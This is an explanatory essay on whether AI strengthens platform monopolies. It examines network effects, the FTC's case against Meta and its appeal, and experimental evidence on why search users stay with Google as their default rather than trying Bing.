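# Network Effects, Aggregators and User Data: Does AI Amplify the Harm of Platform Monopoly?

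## The argument and its links

A platform is a service that connects groups of users. Google Search connects people looking for something with websites that have it and advertisers who want to sell it. Facebook connects friends with each other and with advertisers. Economists, courts and regulators have argued for years over why platforms can grow very large and what harm this does to everyone else. Firms build AI systems partly from what people write and do online, and the largest platforms hold much of that material, so AI might make those platforms stronger or make their strength more damaging.

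Many writers believe AI will amplify the harm of platform monopoly. The economist Zeytoon-Nejad (2026) writes in *AI and the Economy* that AI systems often have economies of scale, network effects and data advantages, so their spread may concentrate markets and leave a few dominant firms with great economic and political influence. The essay offers no measurements, and its argument is a chain of six claims, any of which could be false while the others hold.

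1. Network effects and lock-in bring most users to a few platforms.
2. Those platforms control what users pay attention to.
3. From that position they collect data that rivals cannot.
4. The data makes their AI better.
5. Better AI brings in still more users and carries the platforms' position into new markets.
6. People are worse off as a result.

Links 1, 2 and 6 make up an older complaint about platforms that doesn't depend on AI. Google, for example, could have too much power over advertisers even if chatbots didn't exist. AI adds links 3 to 5. If any of these three fails, a platform may still be too powerful, but its store of data is not what entrenches it in AI.

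### How large the platforms are

Google handles about nine out of ten web searches worldwide. Its share is lower in the United States, at 84.13%, with Microsoft's Bing at 10.52%, according to the trade publication Search Engine Journal, which used figures from the traffic-measurement firm StatCounter. On desktop computers worldwide, Google has roughly 82%. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp, averaged 3.64 billion daily users across its apps in the third quarter of 2026 (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*).

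AI assistants have now reached a comparable scale. OpenAI's ChatGPT has 1.2 billion users, up from one billion two months earlier, and its volume of search-like queries is about a fifth of Google's. Adam Fry, who leads consumer products at OpenAI, gave both figures in an interview reported in *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (Schwartz, 2026). OpenAI has not explained how it compared the queries, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*, so the fifth is a rough guide at best. Google's assistant, Gemini, has passed one billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026), which cites the October results of Google's parent company, Alphabet.

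A share of searches shows how searches are divided among rivals, but a count of users does not show how use is divided, because the same person may be counted for both ChatGPT and Gemini. Economists call using several competing services at once multi-homing. Where it is common, a service can have a billion users and little power over any of them.

### The links one at a time

A network effect exists when a service becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. The effect can be direct, within one group, as when a messaging app becomes worth having once one's friends are on it. It can also be indirect, across groups, as when diners go to the booking site with the most restaurants and restaurants list themselves where the diners are. When network effects are strong enough, the market tips, meaning it moves to one firm or a few. Lock-in is a separate force that keeps users with a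 service they might otherwise leave because switching is inconvenient, the service came installed on their phone, they are in the habit of using it, or the people they know are there. Link 1 would fail if users switched easily or kept using several services at once.

When users gather on one platform, the firm that runs it decides what they see first. Such a firm is an aggregator. It owns the direct relationship with users, so suppliers must reach them on its terms. For example, a hotel that gets most of its bookings from people who search online has to care about its rank in the results. The aggregator has less power over suppliers if they have other good ways to reach customers.

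Market power is the ability to raise price or lower quality without losing enough users to make it unprofitable, and none of this amounts to it yet. The only petrol station for fifty miles has market power, but a much busier one with three others across the road does not. Where a service is free, market power would show up as lower quality, such as more advertisements, weaker privacy or worse results. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), the US District Court for the District of Columbia found that Meta held no monopoly in the relevant market, although it put Facebook's users at more than three billion a month.

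Link 3 depends on "data that rivals cannot collect", but rivals can get some of the three kinds of data more easily than others. User content is what people write, post or upload, such as a restaurant review. Anyone can read a public review, and a rival may be able to copy it. Interaction data is the record of what people do with a service, such as which of ten search results someone clicked. That record stays on the platform's own computers. Personal context is data about one person that a service uses to serve that person, such as the airline confirmation in an inbox that lets an assistant work out when to leave for the airport. The confirmation helps almost nobody else, and the traveller could in principle give it to a competing assistant. The phrase therefore fits interaction data best, and the link fails wherever a rival can buy or gather similar enough data, or do without it.

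An AI model, the subject of link 4, is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers that a computer adjusted to fit examples, rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. A spam filter that improves as people mark messages as junk is a small AI model. The large language models behind assistants learn in stages. In pretraining, a model learns from a large body of text by predicting the next word, much as a phone keyboard suggests the next word of a message. Post-training then tunes the model on examples and feedback, such as a user's thumbs-down on a rude reply. A finished assistant can also support an answer with freshly retrieved web pages, which is called grounding, as when someone asks whether a museum is open today.

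The three kinds of data enter at different stages. User content goes mainly into pretraining. Interaction data is more useful in post-training and in choosing which pages to retrieve, and personal context usually reaches the assistant only when it answers. A platform can therefore have a lot of one kind of data but gain little at the other stages. Its gain at each stage depends on the returns to data, meaning how much each additional unit improves the product. If clicks beyond the first million add almost nothing, a firm with ten million has little advantage over a firm with one million.

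Link 5 is a data feedback loop, in which more users provide more data, the data improves the product, and the better product attracts more users. The link also covers expansion into markets where the platform is not yet strong, as when a search company puts its own assistant at the top of the results page. It is hard to test because large platforms have other advantages. INET's *Neural Network Effects*, which summarises a working paper from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, lists data, computing power and skilled researchers as the scarce inputs to AI, and in 2024 put the cost of pretraining a leading model in the hundreds of millions of dollars. A platform might win at AI because it is rich, or because it can place an assistant in front of its existing users, with their data contributing very little. Rivals would lose whether or not data was the main cause, but if it was not, giving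 them a share of the data would not save them.

Writers tend to be vaguest about link 6. The harm may fall on users who see more advertisements or get worse answers, on advertisers who pay more, on the websites and shops that supply what users come for, or on people who have never used the service. Growth by itself harms nobody; if AI made search better and changed nothing else, users would be better off than before, even with the same monopolist. To establish the link, one has to compare what people get now with what they would get in a less concentrated market, which nobody can observe directly.

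### What "amplify" could mean

A claim that AI amplifies platform monopoly can carry three meanings, and evidence for one may be beside the point for another.

The mildest meaning is that AI makes a platform's data or users more valuable to it, even if market shares don't change. Click records once used only to rank search results might now also help tune an assistant, and each visitor might bring in more money. Alphabet's results fit this reading. According to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), revenue from search and related services rose 12% to $63.35 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and chief executive Sundar Pichai said that investment in AI was driving growth in search queries, which had reached its highest year-on-year rate in five years. Pichai has an obvious interest in that explanation, and the figures cannot separate the value of Google's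 data from the value of its engineers. Evidence against this meaning would be a fall in revenue per user as AI answers displaced the searches that carry advertisements, or a rival with hardly any user data and an equally good product.

A bolder claim is that AI helps a company extend its position in one market into another. Google's Gemini is the case to watch. Rijo reported that Comscore, an audience-measurement firm, put Gemini's share of US prompts across seven assistants at 30% in June 2026, up from 17% in January, while ChatGPT's share fell from 70% to 50%. Earlier figures from Apptopia, which tracks mobile apps, show ChatGPT's share of the app market falling from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% in early 2026 and Gemini's rising from 14.7% to 25.2% (Fortune, 2026). The two series can't be combined because they count different things, and Comscore disclosed neither the size of its panels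 nor its margins of error. But both show Google gaining quickly on a company that started without a search engine or social network.

Google's hold on search may not explain Gemini's gains, because Gemini may simply have become a better product. Meta's huge audience has so far helped it less. In October 2026, Muse, its personal AI agent, had a little over 10 million accounts in the United States and Canada, although it had launched only in August. The claim that owning a platform helps a company win AI users would look weak if Gemini did equally well among people who use nothing else from Google, or if newcomers with models of the same quality kept pace with the platform owners. Gemini's gains are also awkward for anyone worried about concentration, because an incumbent platform was largely responsible for ChatGPT's fall from 70% of prompts to 50%, which left the market for assistants less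 concentrated than before.

AI could also make a given degree of concentration do more harm. The US District Court for the District of Columbia found that content from friends now accounts for only 17% of the time Americans spend on Facebook and 7% on Instagram. AI-recommended short videos from strangers have mostly replaced it. Ten years ago, a user's friend list limited what Facebook could show them. Now the company's software picks from a far larger pool, so Meta could gain discretion over what people watch even if its share of their attention stayed the same. But this change also weakens link 1, because a rival can show strangers' videos to users whose friends aren't on its service. TikTok, whose main feed works this way, arrived in the United States in 2018 and had more than 170 million monthly American users by the start of 2025.

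Showing that concentration is the problem would require evidence that a single AI-run feed does more damage than five competing ones. If the five did just as much damage, the problem would be AI rather than monopoly. Evidence that assistants help people get round a dominant platform, for example by comparing prices across shops it does not favour, would also count against this reading.

### Where the disagreement lies

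Few people dispute that Google handles most of the world's searches or that Facebook is very large. Economists, courts and regulators disagree about the argument from link 3 onward.

Antitrust authorities allege that economies of scale in data help keep Google dominant. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority has described a "catch 22" in which measures to help users choose will do little until rival engines have enough search data to improve. Google answers that extra data brings modest gains and that people pick its engine for its quality. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) uses Bing's search logs to test part of this. It estimates that access to Google's data would raise Bing's click-through rate, a standard measure of how relevant results are, from 23.5% to 24.8%. This small gain favours Google's side of the argument, but the economists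 call this part of their work more speculative than the rest because it needs strong assumptions. They also disclose that Microsoft shared the data, that three of the five have worked at Microsoft Research and that a fourth has consulted for Google in litigation. Their estimate concerns clicks and search rankings, so it leaves open how much an AI assistant gains from records of conversations.

INET's October 2024 summary gives evidence both for and against link 5. INET counted 14 companies with models better than the original GPT-4, described prices close to cost, and judged network effects weaker for AI models than for social media. But it also warned that data feedback loops, users' inertia and the use of strong AI to build stronger AI could still leave the market with a monopoly or a handful of firms. Two years later, both outcomes remain plausible. The early leader among assistants has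 lost a good deal of ground, much of it to a company that was already a giant.

The federal court in Washington that cleared Meta in 2025 had ruled a year earlier that Google was a monopolist and had behaved anticompetitively. Such rulings don't measure how much ordinary people lose. For search, Allcott and colleagues estimate that the loss is small. US desktop users would each gain about $6 a year if inertia and mistaken beliefs about quality did not affect their choice between Google and Bing. The model does not explicitly cover harm to advertisers, and it leaves out the political influence of a few very large firms, which worries Zeytoon-Nejad.

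## Network effects: how a market tips and how it can come undone

The argument that AI strengthens platform monopoly depends on how strong network effects are and how long they last. Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro set out the economics of direct network effects, such as those among friends on a messaging app, in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (1985).

The usual starting point for indirect effects is *Platform Competition in Two-Sided Markets* (2003), in which Jean-Charles Rochet and Jean Tirole analysed how platforms compete for two groups at once, as YouTube does for viewers and video makers. Such a platform often charges one group nothing and earns its money from the other. Facebook and Instagram have always been free to use, while Meta's advertising revenue reached $161 billion in 2024. Sometimes only one group benefits from the other's growth. Advertisers want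 a bigger audience, but the audience doesn't want more advertisers. The US District Court for the District of Columbia noted in the case against Meta that when Facebook removed all advertisements for a small group of users, they spent 7% more time on it.

### How a market tips

Suppose Ana and 100 people she knows all use app A. The app is worth 5 to her for features such as its camera and speed, plus 0.1 for each of the 100 others she knows there, or 15 in total. App B's better features are worth 7 to her, and she would also gain 0.1 for each person she could reach there. If everyone moved to B, Ana would get 17. If she moved alone, she would reach nobody and get 7, down from 15. The other 100 face the same choice, so nobody moves first, although all 101 would be better off on B.

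Once *k* of the 100 others have moved, A is worth 5 + 0.1 × (100 − *k*) to Ana and B is worth 7 + 0.1 × *k*. Both are worth 11 when *k* is 40. She stays if fewer than 40 have moved and moves if more than 40 have. Her move makes B more attractive to those still on A, so they follow until everyone is on B. The market can also tip to A, the worse app. If both apps launched on the same day and more than 60 of the others happened to choose A, Ana would choose A too.

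The threshold is half the group, minus the gap in quality divided by twice the value of each contact, which here gives 50 − 2 ÷ 0.2 = 40. If nobody else were on B, its own features would have to be worth more than 15 to win Ana over, three times as much as A's. Facebook made a similar point to investors in 2012. Its talking points for a call that May, which the FTC (the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition authority) later used as evidence, included the line "our network effects are substantial" and the claim that users would find it hard to leave behind their friends and the effort they had put into their profiles.

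### What keeps a market from tipping

In the example, Ana must choose one app. If she can keep both, she has her friends on A and the better features of B, which is worth 17 minus the inconvenience of running two apps. As long as that inconvenience is less than 2, she adds B without waiting for anyone else. Multi-homing like this is normal in social media. About 240 million Americans use Facebook each month, 225 million use Instagram and more than 170 million use TikTok, out of 250 to 300 million who are over 13, so most users of any one of these apps must also use another.

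Two apps can also survive because users' tastes differ. Suppose 20 of the 100 are keen photographers, and B's features are worth 16 to each of them. They move at once, because 16 is more than 15. Ana and the other 80 stay, because 20 departures are too few to make them move, so the market remains split. With 45 photographers, everyone else would follow them to B, because 45 departures exceed the threshold of 40.

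Small circles of contacts have a similar effect. Ana may care about only five of the 100, at 2 points each. Her total on A is still 15, but now she will switch as soon as three of the five have switched, and five people can agree to do that in one conversation. Different circles can then end up on different apps.

### How TikTok got round the problem

Facebook and Instagram were built around a social graph, a record of who knows whom, and filled each person's feed with posts from friends. TikTok gave new users something to watch before any of their friends had joined. Its algorithm uses what a user has done so far to predict which of the app's videos she will most want to see next. People spend more than 70% of their time on TikTok in the For You feed, which this algorithm assembles.

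Meta copied the format as Reels, adding it to Instagram in 2020 and to Facebook in 2021. In the two years to January 2025, the share of Americans' Facebook time spent on friends' content fell by almost a quarter, to 17%. On Instagram, it fell by more than a third, to 7%.

AI was only one of the reasons for the change, which the District Court traced to six developments. Smartphone ownership rose from 35% of Americans in 2011 to 91% in 2024, and people began keeping up with friends in group chats. Mobile data became fast and cheap enough for video. Friend lists filled up with people whom users no longer saw, and fewer people wanted to post publicly. Recommendation algorithms improved, and TikTok arrived. Only about one in 20 active Facebook users now puts an original post in the News Feed on a given day. A friend who never posts adds nothing to anyone's feed, so part of this network effect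 would have faded even without AI.

Meta's own experiments suggest that little of the network effect was left. Facebook raised the amount of friends' content by 20% for some users and cut it by 20% for others, and the time both groups spent on the app hardly changed. When Instagram introduced Reels, it withheld the feature from a control group. Users who had Reels spent almost 50% more time on the app and were about 5% less likely to stop using it. Time spent is a poor guide to how much people value something, though, since a photograph of a newborn niece takes three seconds to look at but may be the reason someone opens the app.

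If each contact is worth 0.017 to Ana instead of 0.1, to match the 17% of Facebook time that goes to friends' content, App A gives her 5 + 1.7 = 6.7. Moving to B by herself gives her 7, so she switches, and so does everyone else, without needing to coordinate. With Instagram's 7%, A would be worth only 5.7.

These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured what a friend's presence is worth, and the result is sensitive to them. Ana gains by moving alone only if each contact is worth less than 0.02. At 0.03, she would again wait for others, although 17 of them would now be enough rather than 41. The example also assumes that A's owner does nothing. If A copies B's features and its value rises from 5 to 7, Ana gets 8.7 by staying and 7 by leaving, so even a weak network effect can decide between two equally good apps when she can use only one. TikTok told Australian regulators that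 its videos, Reels and YouTube's Shorts are virtually indistinguishable.

### What the Meta case tested

The FTC sued Meta at the end of 2020. It said that Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and a small network called MeWe made up a market for "personal social networking", meaning keeping up with friends and family. According to the FTC, Meta had held a monopoly there since 2011 and had protected it by buying Instagram in 2012 and the messaging service WhatsApp in 2014. On this account, Meta acted like the owner of A in the example, buying B before 40 people could move. The American Antitrust Institute (2026), a nonprofit that supports stricter competition enforcement, points to an email in which Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, agreed that buying Instagram would "neutralize a potential competitor". The FTC had approved both purchases at the time.

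Meta answered that people mostly use its apps to watch strangers' videos, as they do on TikTok and YouTube, so those two apps belong in the same market. Courts usually settle such disputes with the hypothetical-monopolist test. If a single firm that made every pencil could profitably charge about 5% more than the competitive price, pencils are a market. If too many buyers would switch to pens, the market has to include pens. Facebook is free, so the court asked instead whether a firm that owned both Facebook and Instagram would profit from making them about 5% worse, for example by adding advertisements. No evidence in the case measured that directly, so the court relied on one experiment, several occasions when an app suddenly disappeared, and Meta's records of how people used their phones.

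John List, an economist who testified as Meta's expert, ran the experiment. He recruited 6,000 people, tracked their phone apps for four weeks, then divided them at random. For the next four weeks he paid one group $4 for every hour they cut from Facebook or Instagram, while the others received a fixed weekly sum. The paid group cut its time by about two-thirds. Excluding the phone's web browser, which can be used for many other things, those who gave up Facebook time moved most of it to YouTube, then Instagram, then TikTok. Those who gave up Instagram time went to YouTube, then Facebook, then TikTok.

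People spend a lot of time on YouTube anyway, so List also compared each app's share of the freed time with its share of ordinary phone time. An app that normally takes 10% of someone's phone time and gets 10% of the freed time scores 1, and a score above 1 means it is a substitute. As a substitute for Facebook, Instagram scored 4, TikTok 2.7, YouTube 2.1 and Snapchat 1.9. As a substitute for Instagram, TikTok scored 2.7, YouTube 2.5, Facebook 2.4 and Snapchat 2.1.

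The court set this beside four occasions on which an app went missing:

| Event | Length | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube outage, 2018 | 90 minutes | 6% more people used Facebook's mobile app, and time on Facebook rose 7% |
| Indian ban on TikTok, 2020 | Nine months of data | Time on Facebook rose more than 60%, and time on Instagram 150% |
| Outage of Meta's apps, October 2021 | Several hours | TikTok gained the most use, then YouTube; Snapchat gained less than a third as much as TikTok |
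| TikTok shutdown in the US, January 2025 | About half a day | Time on Instagram rose 58% or 72%, and on Facebook 10% or 12%, depending on the measure |

Use of Meta's apps in India might have grown even without the ban, so List compared India with a weighted average of other countries whose earlier pattern of use matched India's. In this synthetic India, time on Facebook did not change over the nine months and time on Instagram rose only about 25%, so the ban roughly doubled Instagram use.

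The 2021 outage of Meta's apps could not show whether one person would leave while her friends stayed, because everyone's friends disappeared from the apps at the same moment. The payment experiment comes much closer to Ana's position, because most friends of the people in the paid group carried on as before. For $4 an hour, the paid group gave up two-thirds of their hours, most of which were evidently worth less than $4 to them even with their friends still there. But they kept the remaining third, which may have been the time they spent looking at friends' posts, and the highest score went to Instagram, another Meta app built on the same kind of friendships.

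The court concluded that the market includes TikTok and YouTube, which gives Meta around 30% of the time people spend. If YouTube is excluded, Meta has 54% of time and 62% of daily users, according to the FTC's own expert, Scott Hemphill. Courts have generally looked for shares of at least 65%. Meta's share also seemed to be falling. It was 58% in 2022 on the same definition, although that figure came from a different expert.

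### The FTC's objections and the appeal

The FTC warned the court against the "Cellophane fallacy", named after a 1956 case over the packaging material. A monopolist raises its price until customers are about to leave. Anyone who then studies those customers sees them switching to many other products and may conclude that the monopolist has many rivals, when the high price caused the switching. The court replied that this could not explain why people moved to Meta's apps when TikTok disappeared, or why TikTok ranked among the closest substitutes. It also thought Meta's "price" was probably not distorting much, since removing all ads raised time on Facebook by only 7%, whereas Meta estimated that users who had downloaded TikTok spent 17% to 26% less time on Facebook.

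Six economists dispute that reasoning on appeal in the *Brief for Amici Curiae Professors of Economics in Support of Reversal* (Salop, Collard-Wexler, Ederer and colleagues, 2026). They note that a monopolist who gains only 7% more use by dropping its advertisements has every reason to keep them, so the small response is compatible with monopoly. They also object to treating outages as a test of substitution. In a power cut people light candles or go to an air-conditioned cinema, but neither limits what an electricity monopoly can charge. This objection is strong against evidence from a 90-minute outage but much weaker against nine months of data from India. The 7% response doesn't establish monopoly either, because a firm facing strong competition might also see little gain from dropping its advertisements.

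The FTC also argued that Meta operates in two markets, much as a town's only supermarket can compete with pet shops on pet food while people still have nowhere else to buy groceries. The court answered that users were already leaving for TikTok before Meta had any Reels to offer, so TikTok must have been replacing friends' posts. In the trial that withheld Reels from some users, those who had them also spent less time on the Instagram feed. Salop and colleagues reply that several markets can exist at once, as with light beer inside beer, and that the court never asked whether a single owner of all the friend-sharing apps could profitably make them worse. They cite the tripling of advertisements in Facebook's mobile feed between 2014 and 2022 as a sign that it could. The court had described that increase as Meta's usual practice of adding advertisements to a new product only after people had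 started using it.

Finally, the FTC said that some users care especially about their friends' posts and that Meta takes advantage of them by showing them more ads. The evidence for this was weak. Facebook Stories has the highest share of friends' content of any Facebook feature but shows fewer ads than the main feed, and a new tab that shows only friends' posts has no ads.

On balance, the experiments are good evidence that Meta's feeds compete with TikTok and YouTube for idle time. They are much weaker evidence about people who use Facebook to keep up with relatives, because nobody tested where those people would go if Facebook became slightly but permanently worse. The court admitted that none of its evidence met the 5% test, but noted that the FTC had offered no measurements of substitution.

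Much of the appeal concerns the date at which Meta's monopoly power should be judged. The district court read the law as letting the FTC stop only a violation that is happening or about to happen, so it asked whether Meta was a monopolist in 2025. It accepted that friend-sharing apps "may have been a market unto themselves" in 2020, when the FTC sued. *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing* (Koenig, 2026) reports that the FTC wants the appeals court to judge Meta's position as of 2020. Twenty-eight states and the District of Columbia also argue that the district court was wrong to require a current or imminent violation (MLex, *US states file amicus brief in support of FTC*, 2026). Salop and colleagues add that the ruling rewards delay, since a monopolist can collect its profits while it waits for the market to change.

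Factual findings are hard to overturn on appeal and legal errors are easier to attack, which helps explain the attention to dates. The American Antitrust Institute argues that the court also made legal errors in defining the market, and that a share above 50% can be enough for monopoly power. MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026) reports that Meta urged the appeals court in August 2026 to reject the case, pointing out that friends supply less than 15% of the posts in Facebook's feed and 5% of those in Instagram's. The case was still pending in October, when the FTC again pressed for its revival (MediaPost, *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta*, 2026). Even if the FTC wins on timing, that would not show that the network effect survives today, because a market can stay tipped for ten years, harm people throughout, and then come undone.

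### The network effects that remain

Recommended content has made friends a weaker reason to use Facebook's feed. Messaging still depends on friends, because Ana can watch strangers' videos anywhere but can message her friends only on services they use. By 2018 Facebook users were sending 63 private messages for every post, so much of the direct network effect may have moved from the feed to messaging. The case barely addressed this, since both sides agreed that WhatsApp was outside the market. Ordinary text messages and small circles of friends limit lock-in to a messaging service but don't remove it.

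TikTok has tried to build its own friend network by prompting people to import their contacts and adding a separate tab for friends' videos, but neither has worked well. Fewer than 10% of users import contacts, by one TikTok executive's estimate, and the tab gets about 1% of time spent on the app. TikTok grew without having to overcome Facebook's network effect, and it still hasn't built a friend network like the one Facebook had in 2012.

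The indirect effect between viewers and video makers also survives. An algorithm can't recommend good videos from a small, dull collection, and people have little reason to make videos for an app without an audience. When Meta launched Reels, it had to give creators the means to make them, redesign its video player and train a large AI model. It spent about $4 billion on Reels in 2024 and was on course to spend $4.5 billion in 2025. TikTok estimated that the switch would cost Meta another 6% of its 2022 advertising revenue, because Reels carried fewer advertisements. Many creators weaken this effect considerably by posting the same video to TikTok, Instagram and YouTube, so a new app doesn't need to persuade them to leave another app, only to upload the video there too.

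The effect of viewing data is the hardest to estimate. The algorithm learns what to recommend from what people watch and skip, and each viewer's behaviour can improve recommendations for others with similar tastes. An app with many viewers therefore has an advantage over one with few. How large the advantage is, and whether it levels off, depends on the returns to data. In the example, suppose B's recommendations are worth 4 to Ana until 30 people have used the app for a while, and 7 after that. Even with contacts worth just 0.017 each, she now gets 6.7 on A and 4 on B, so she stays on A. If everyone else does the same, B never reaches 30 users.

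This trap is easier to escape than the original one. A rival has to win over Ana's particular friends, but viewing data can come from anyone with roughly similar tastes, so the owner of B could pay its first 30 viewers or find them in another city. The history so far suggests that this takes a lot of money. The court described Reels, YouTube Shorts and Snapchat's Spotlight as copies of TikTok, and all three started inside apps that already had large audiences and libraries. TikTok, a newcomer without a friend network, did break into a market that looked closed, but it is a single case. A start-up without viewers, creators or billions of dollars would still face two of the old barriers, and it would need a recommendation system good enough to compete with TikTok's.

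## Why users stay: switching costs, defaults and inattention

People leaving a messaging app have to consider whether their friends will follow, but they can change search engines on their own. Direct network effects therefore do little to explain why Google handles nine in ten searches. Many people stay because they think Google is better. Others may stay for reasons that have little to do with quality, and a remedy that addresses one of those reasons may not address the others.

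### Four causes and their traces in data

A switching cost is anything a user must spend or give up to move to a rival, such as time, money, a familiar layout or, with an AI assistant, what it remembers about her. A user held back by a switching cost would prefer the rival but doesn't think moving is worth the trouble. She moves as soon as somebody makes it easy, for example by walking her through the settings menu.

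A default is the option a user gets by doing nothing. Vasquez Duque (2025), in *The Magical Number 2 (Minus Two)*, compares how many people use a product when it is the default with how many would pick it if they had to choose. If 90 in 100 people use the default search engine and 70 would have chosen it, the default adds 20 users in every 100. Yongmin Chen and Marius Schwartz (2025), in *The Counterintuitive Economics of Default Positions*, note that in the 1990s Microsoft's Internet Explorer rose from 20% to 90% of users at internet providers that made it the default browser, but only from 20% to 30% at other providers. Defaults determine which product people start with, but something else must explain why they stay.

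Inattention is one possible reason users stay with a product. An inattentive user never considers switching, so she keeps whatever she has, even a product she would reject if asked to choose. If her default search engine changes from Google to Bing, she keeps using Bing until something prompts her to switch back.

Unlike an inattentive user, a user who wrongly thinks Bing is poor has deliberately chosen Google, so she will choose it again if asked. Her choice changes only after she has used Bing for a while.

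### What a captive user is worth

*Markets with Consumer Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 1987) analysed the economics of switching costs, and *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007) surveyed the field. Firms compete hard for new customers, often with low prices, then charge them more once leaving has become difficult. For example, a bank that pays students to open accounts expects to earn the money back.

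Search engines make users put up with advertisements and tracking instead of paying money. In the model of Chen and Schwartz, everyone knows how good both engines are, and people differ only in how much trouble it is for them to switch. Suppose Google is the default, its results are worth 10 to each user and Bing's are worth 8, and the trouble of switching ranges evenly from 0 to 5. Suppose also that each firm's advertising revenue per user equals the annoyance its advertisements cause that user. Google's most profitable level of annoyance is then 4 per user, and Bing's is 1, so Google offers users a net value of 6 and Bing offers 7. Only the one in five users whose trouble is below 1 switch to Bing. The rest stay with Google, even though its better results don't make up for its more annoying advertisements.

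Now suppose everyone can choose an engine at no cost. Google can then show advertising worth at most 2, the gap in quality, and every user chooses Google and gets 8. Users are better off, but Bing loses its fifth of the market. Real users have different tastes, so a choice screen would not eliminate the weaker firm, as the two economists acknowledge. But if search engines improve much with use, a choice screen might leave that firm with too few users to improve.

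Splitting the defaults evenly between the two firms is worse for users in their model, at least at first, because Bing also gains captive users and both firms add advertisements. Hovenkamp (2024), in *The Competitive Effects of Search Engine Defaults*, is more favourable to defaults for weaker firms, finding that narrow ones can encourage investment, while a dominant firm's broad defaults usually hurt users and discourage entry. Chen and Schwartz object that he assumes every user has the same switching cost.

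### Paying people to try Bing

Allcott and colleagues ran an experiment that can tell these causes apart. In March and April 2024 they recruited Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys. On their desktop or laptop computers, 2,354 of them installed a browser extension that logged their searches from two weeks before the experiment until two months after it began. Of the 1,461 who stayed to the end, 96% had been using Google. The economists assigned the Google users at random to four groups:

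- The control group learned how to change their browser bookmarks, which had nothing to do with search.
- The active-choice group said which engine they wanted as their default and got step-by-step help in setting it.
- The default-change group could earn $10 by using Bing for two days, and heard nothing more about it.
- The switch-bonus group could earn $1, $10 or $25 by using Bing for two weeks, and then made the same guided choice as the active-choice group.

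In an experiment that removed the trouble of switching and made Google users pay attention to their choice of search engine, only 1.2% moved to Bing. That is about two people in a group of 149, so the figure is imprecise, but it is clearly small.

Far more people switched to Bing after a paid trial than after an active choice. In the $10 switch-bonus group, 58% moved to Bing for the two weeks, and 33% of those kept it when they could choose freely. People who accept $10 to try Bing may like it more to begin with, so it is fairer to compare everyone in each group, including those who refused the money. At the end of the experiment, Bing had 22% of the switch-bonus group's searches and 2.5% of the active-choice group's.

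People who were paid $10 to try Bing rated it higher afterwards, and the gap they saw between it and Google shrank by about a third. Among those who kept using Bing and answered an exit survey, 66% said it was better than they had expected and 57% said they had got used to it. Some of the change may be habit rather than corrected belief, since people can also get used to a product they had judged correctly. Allcott and colleagues found that treating all of the change as habit left their predicted market shares almost unchanged.

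The default-change group provides the best evidence of inattention. The researchers offered its members $10 to use Bing for two days, and 81% accepted. Among those who switched, Bing's share was 66% after one week, 60% after two and 46% after two months. When the researchers asked those who stayed with Bing why, 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or that it was too much effort, and 38% said they preferred Bing.

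Bing users behaved differently. When they had to choose a search engine, 14% switched to Google, and paying them to use Google for two weeks did not persuade a larger share. They seem to have already known what Google was like. However, the sample included only 65 Bing users.

For some people in the $10 group, the extension secretly reversed the order of Bing's results on each page. Google users had expected Bing to be almost as bad as this. People who saw the reversed results rated Bing lower than others who tried it, but their use of Bing fell by only 3.4 percentage points, too little to rule out chance. The true effect could be as large as 9 points.

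### Simulated policies

The economists then fitted a model to these results. In it, the share of people who use the engine that is not their default is

(1 − φ) × S(Δ − c)

Here φ is the fraction of people who never pay attention, Δ is how much better the other engine seems than the default, and c is the cost of switching, spread over the time a person will use the new engine. S gives the fraction of people whose personal tastes are enough to make them favour the other engine.

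The estimate of c is 0.4 cents per two weeks, which is negligible, and the estimate of φ is 34%, with a plausible range of 20% to 41%. For users of Google's Chrome browser, Δ is −$3.20, so the typical user would want $3.20 to use Bing for two weeks. Trying Bing reduces this by only 21 cents, but even that small change matters because many people barely care which engine they use. Offering users $1 moved 31% of searches to Bing, while offering $25 still left about a quarter on Google.

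| Simulated change | Google's share | Gain or loss per user per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | – |
| Everyone chooses actively | 89.1% | +$5.47 |
| Everyone knows how good both engines are | 79.7% | +$0.32 |
| No frictions: both of the above | 75.8% | +$5.92 |
| Choice screen on Chrome only | 87.6% | +$0.07 |
| Bing is the default on every browser | 50.1% | −$72.93 |
| Bing is the default for two weeks, then a choice screen | 74.1% | +$0.06 |

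With no frictions, Bing's share rises from 11% to 24%. Correcting users' beliefs about Bing adds 9 points by itself and active choice adds none, but the two together add 13. A Chrome user who never thinks about search and also believes Bing is poor has two reasons to stay with Google, so removing one leaves the other.

Most of the $5.92 gain would go to people who use Microsoft's Edge browser, where Bing is the default. They would gain about $42 a year each, because many of them prefer Google but have never changed the setting. Chrome users would gain 61 cents. By this measure, Microsoft's default harms its users far more than Google's does, although the calculation excludes any improvement that stronger competition might bring.

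Making Bing the default everywhere would shift 39 percentage points of market share to Bing, but inattentive people would stay on it even if they strongly preferred Google. The estimated loss of $73 a year assumes nobody's preference is worth more than $25 every two weeks; doubling that limit raises the loss to about $110. Letting people choose after two weeks on Bing would shift 15 percentage points with almost no loss to them.

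Google spends about $26 billion a year on default positions, which seems odd if hardly anyone would switch when asked. The experiment suggests that defaults keep users mainly because they never find out what the rival is like. This explains only part of Google's share, since three-quarters of users would still choose it without any frictions.

These results come from desktop computers, which carried 55% of web traffic in 2023. Switching may be harder on a phone. The Competition and Markets Authority's *Consultation* (2026) reports that changing Chrome's search engine on a mobile device takes four to six steps, and on Android the home screen search bar has a separate setting. *Competition by Design* (Kandula, Cohney and Mayer, 2026) describes an experiment that automatically changes the default on people's iPhones, but it reports no results.

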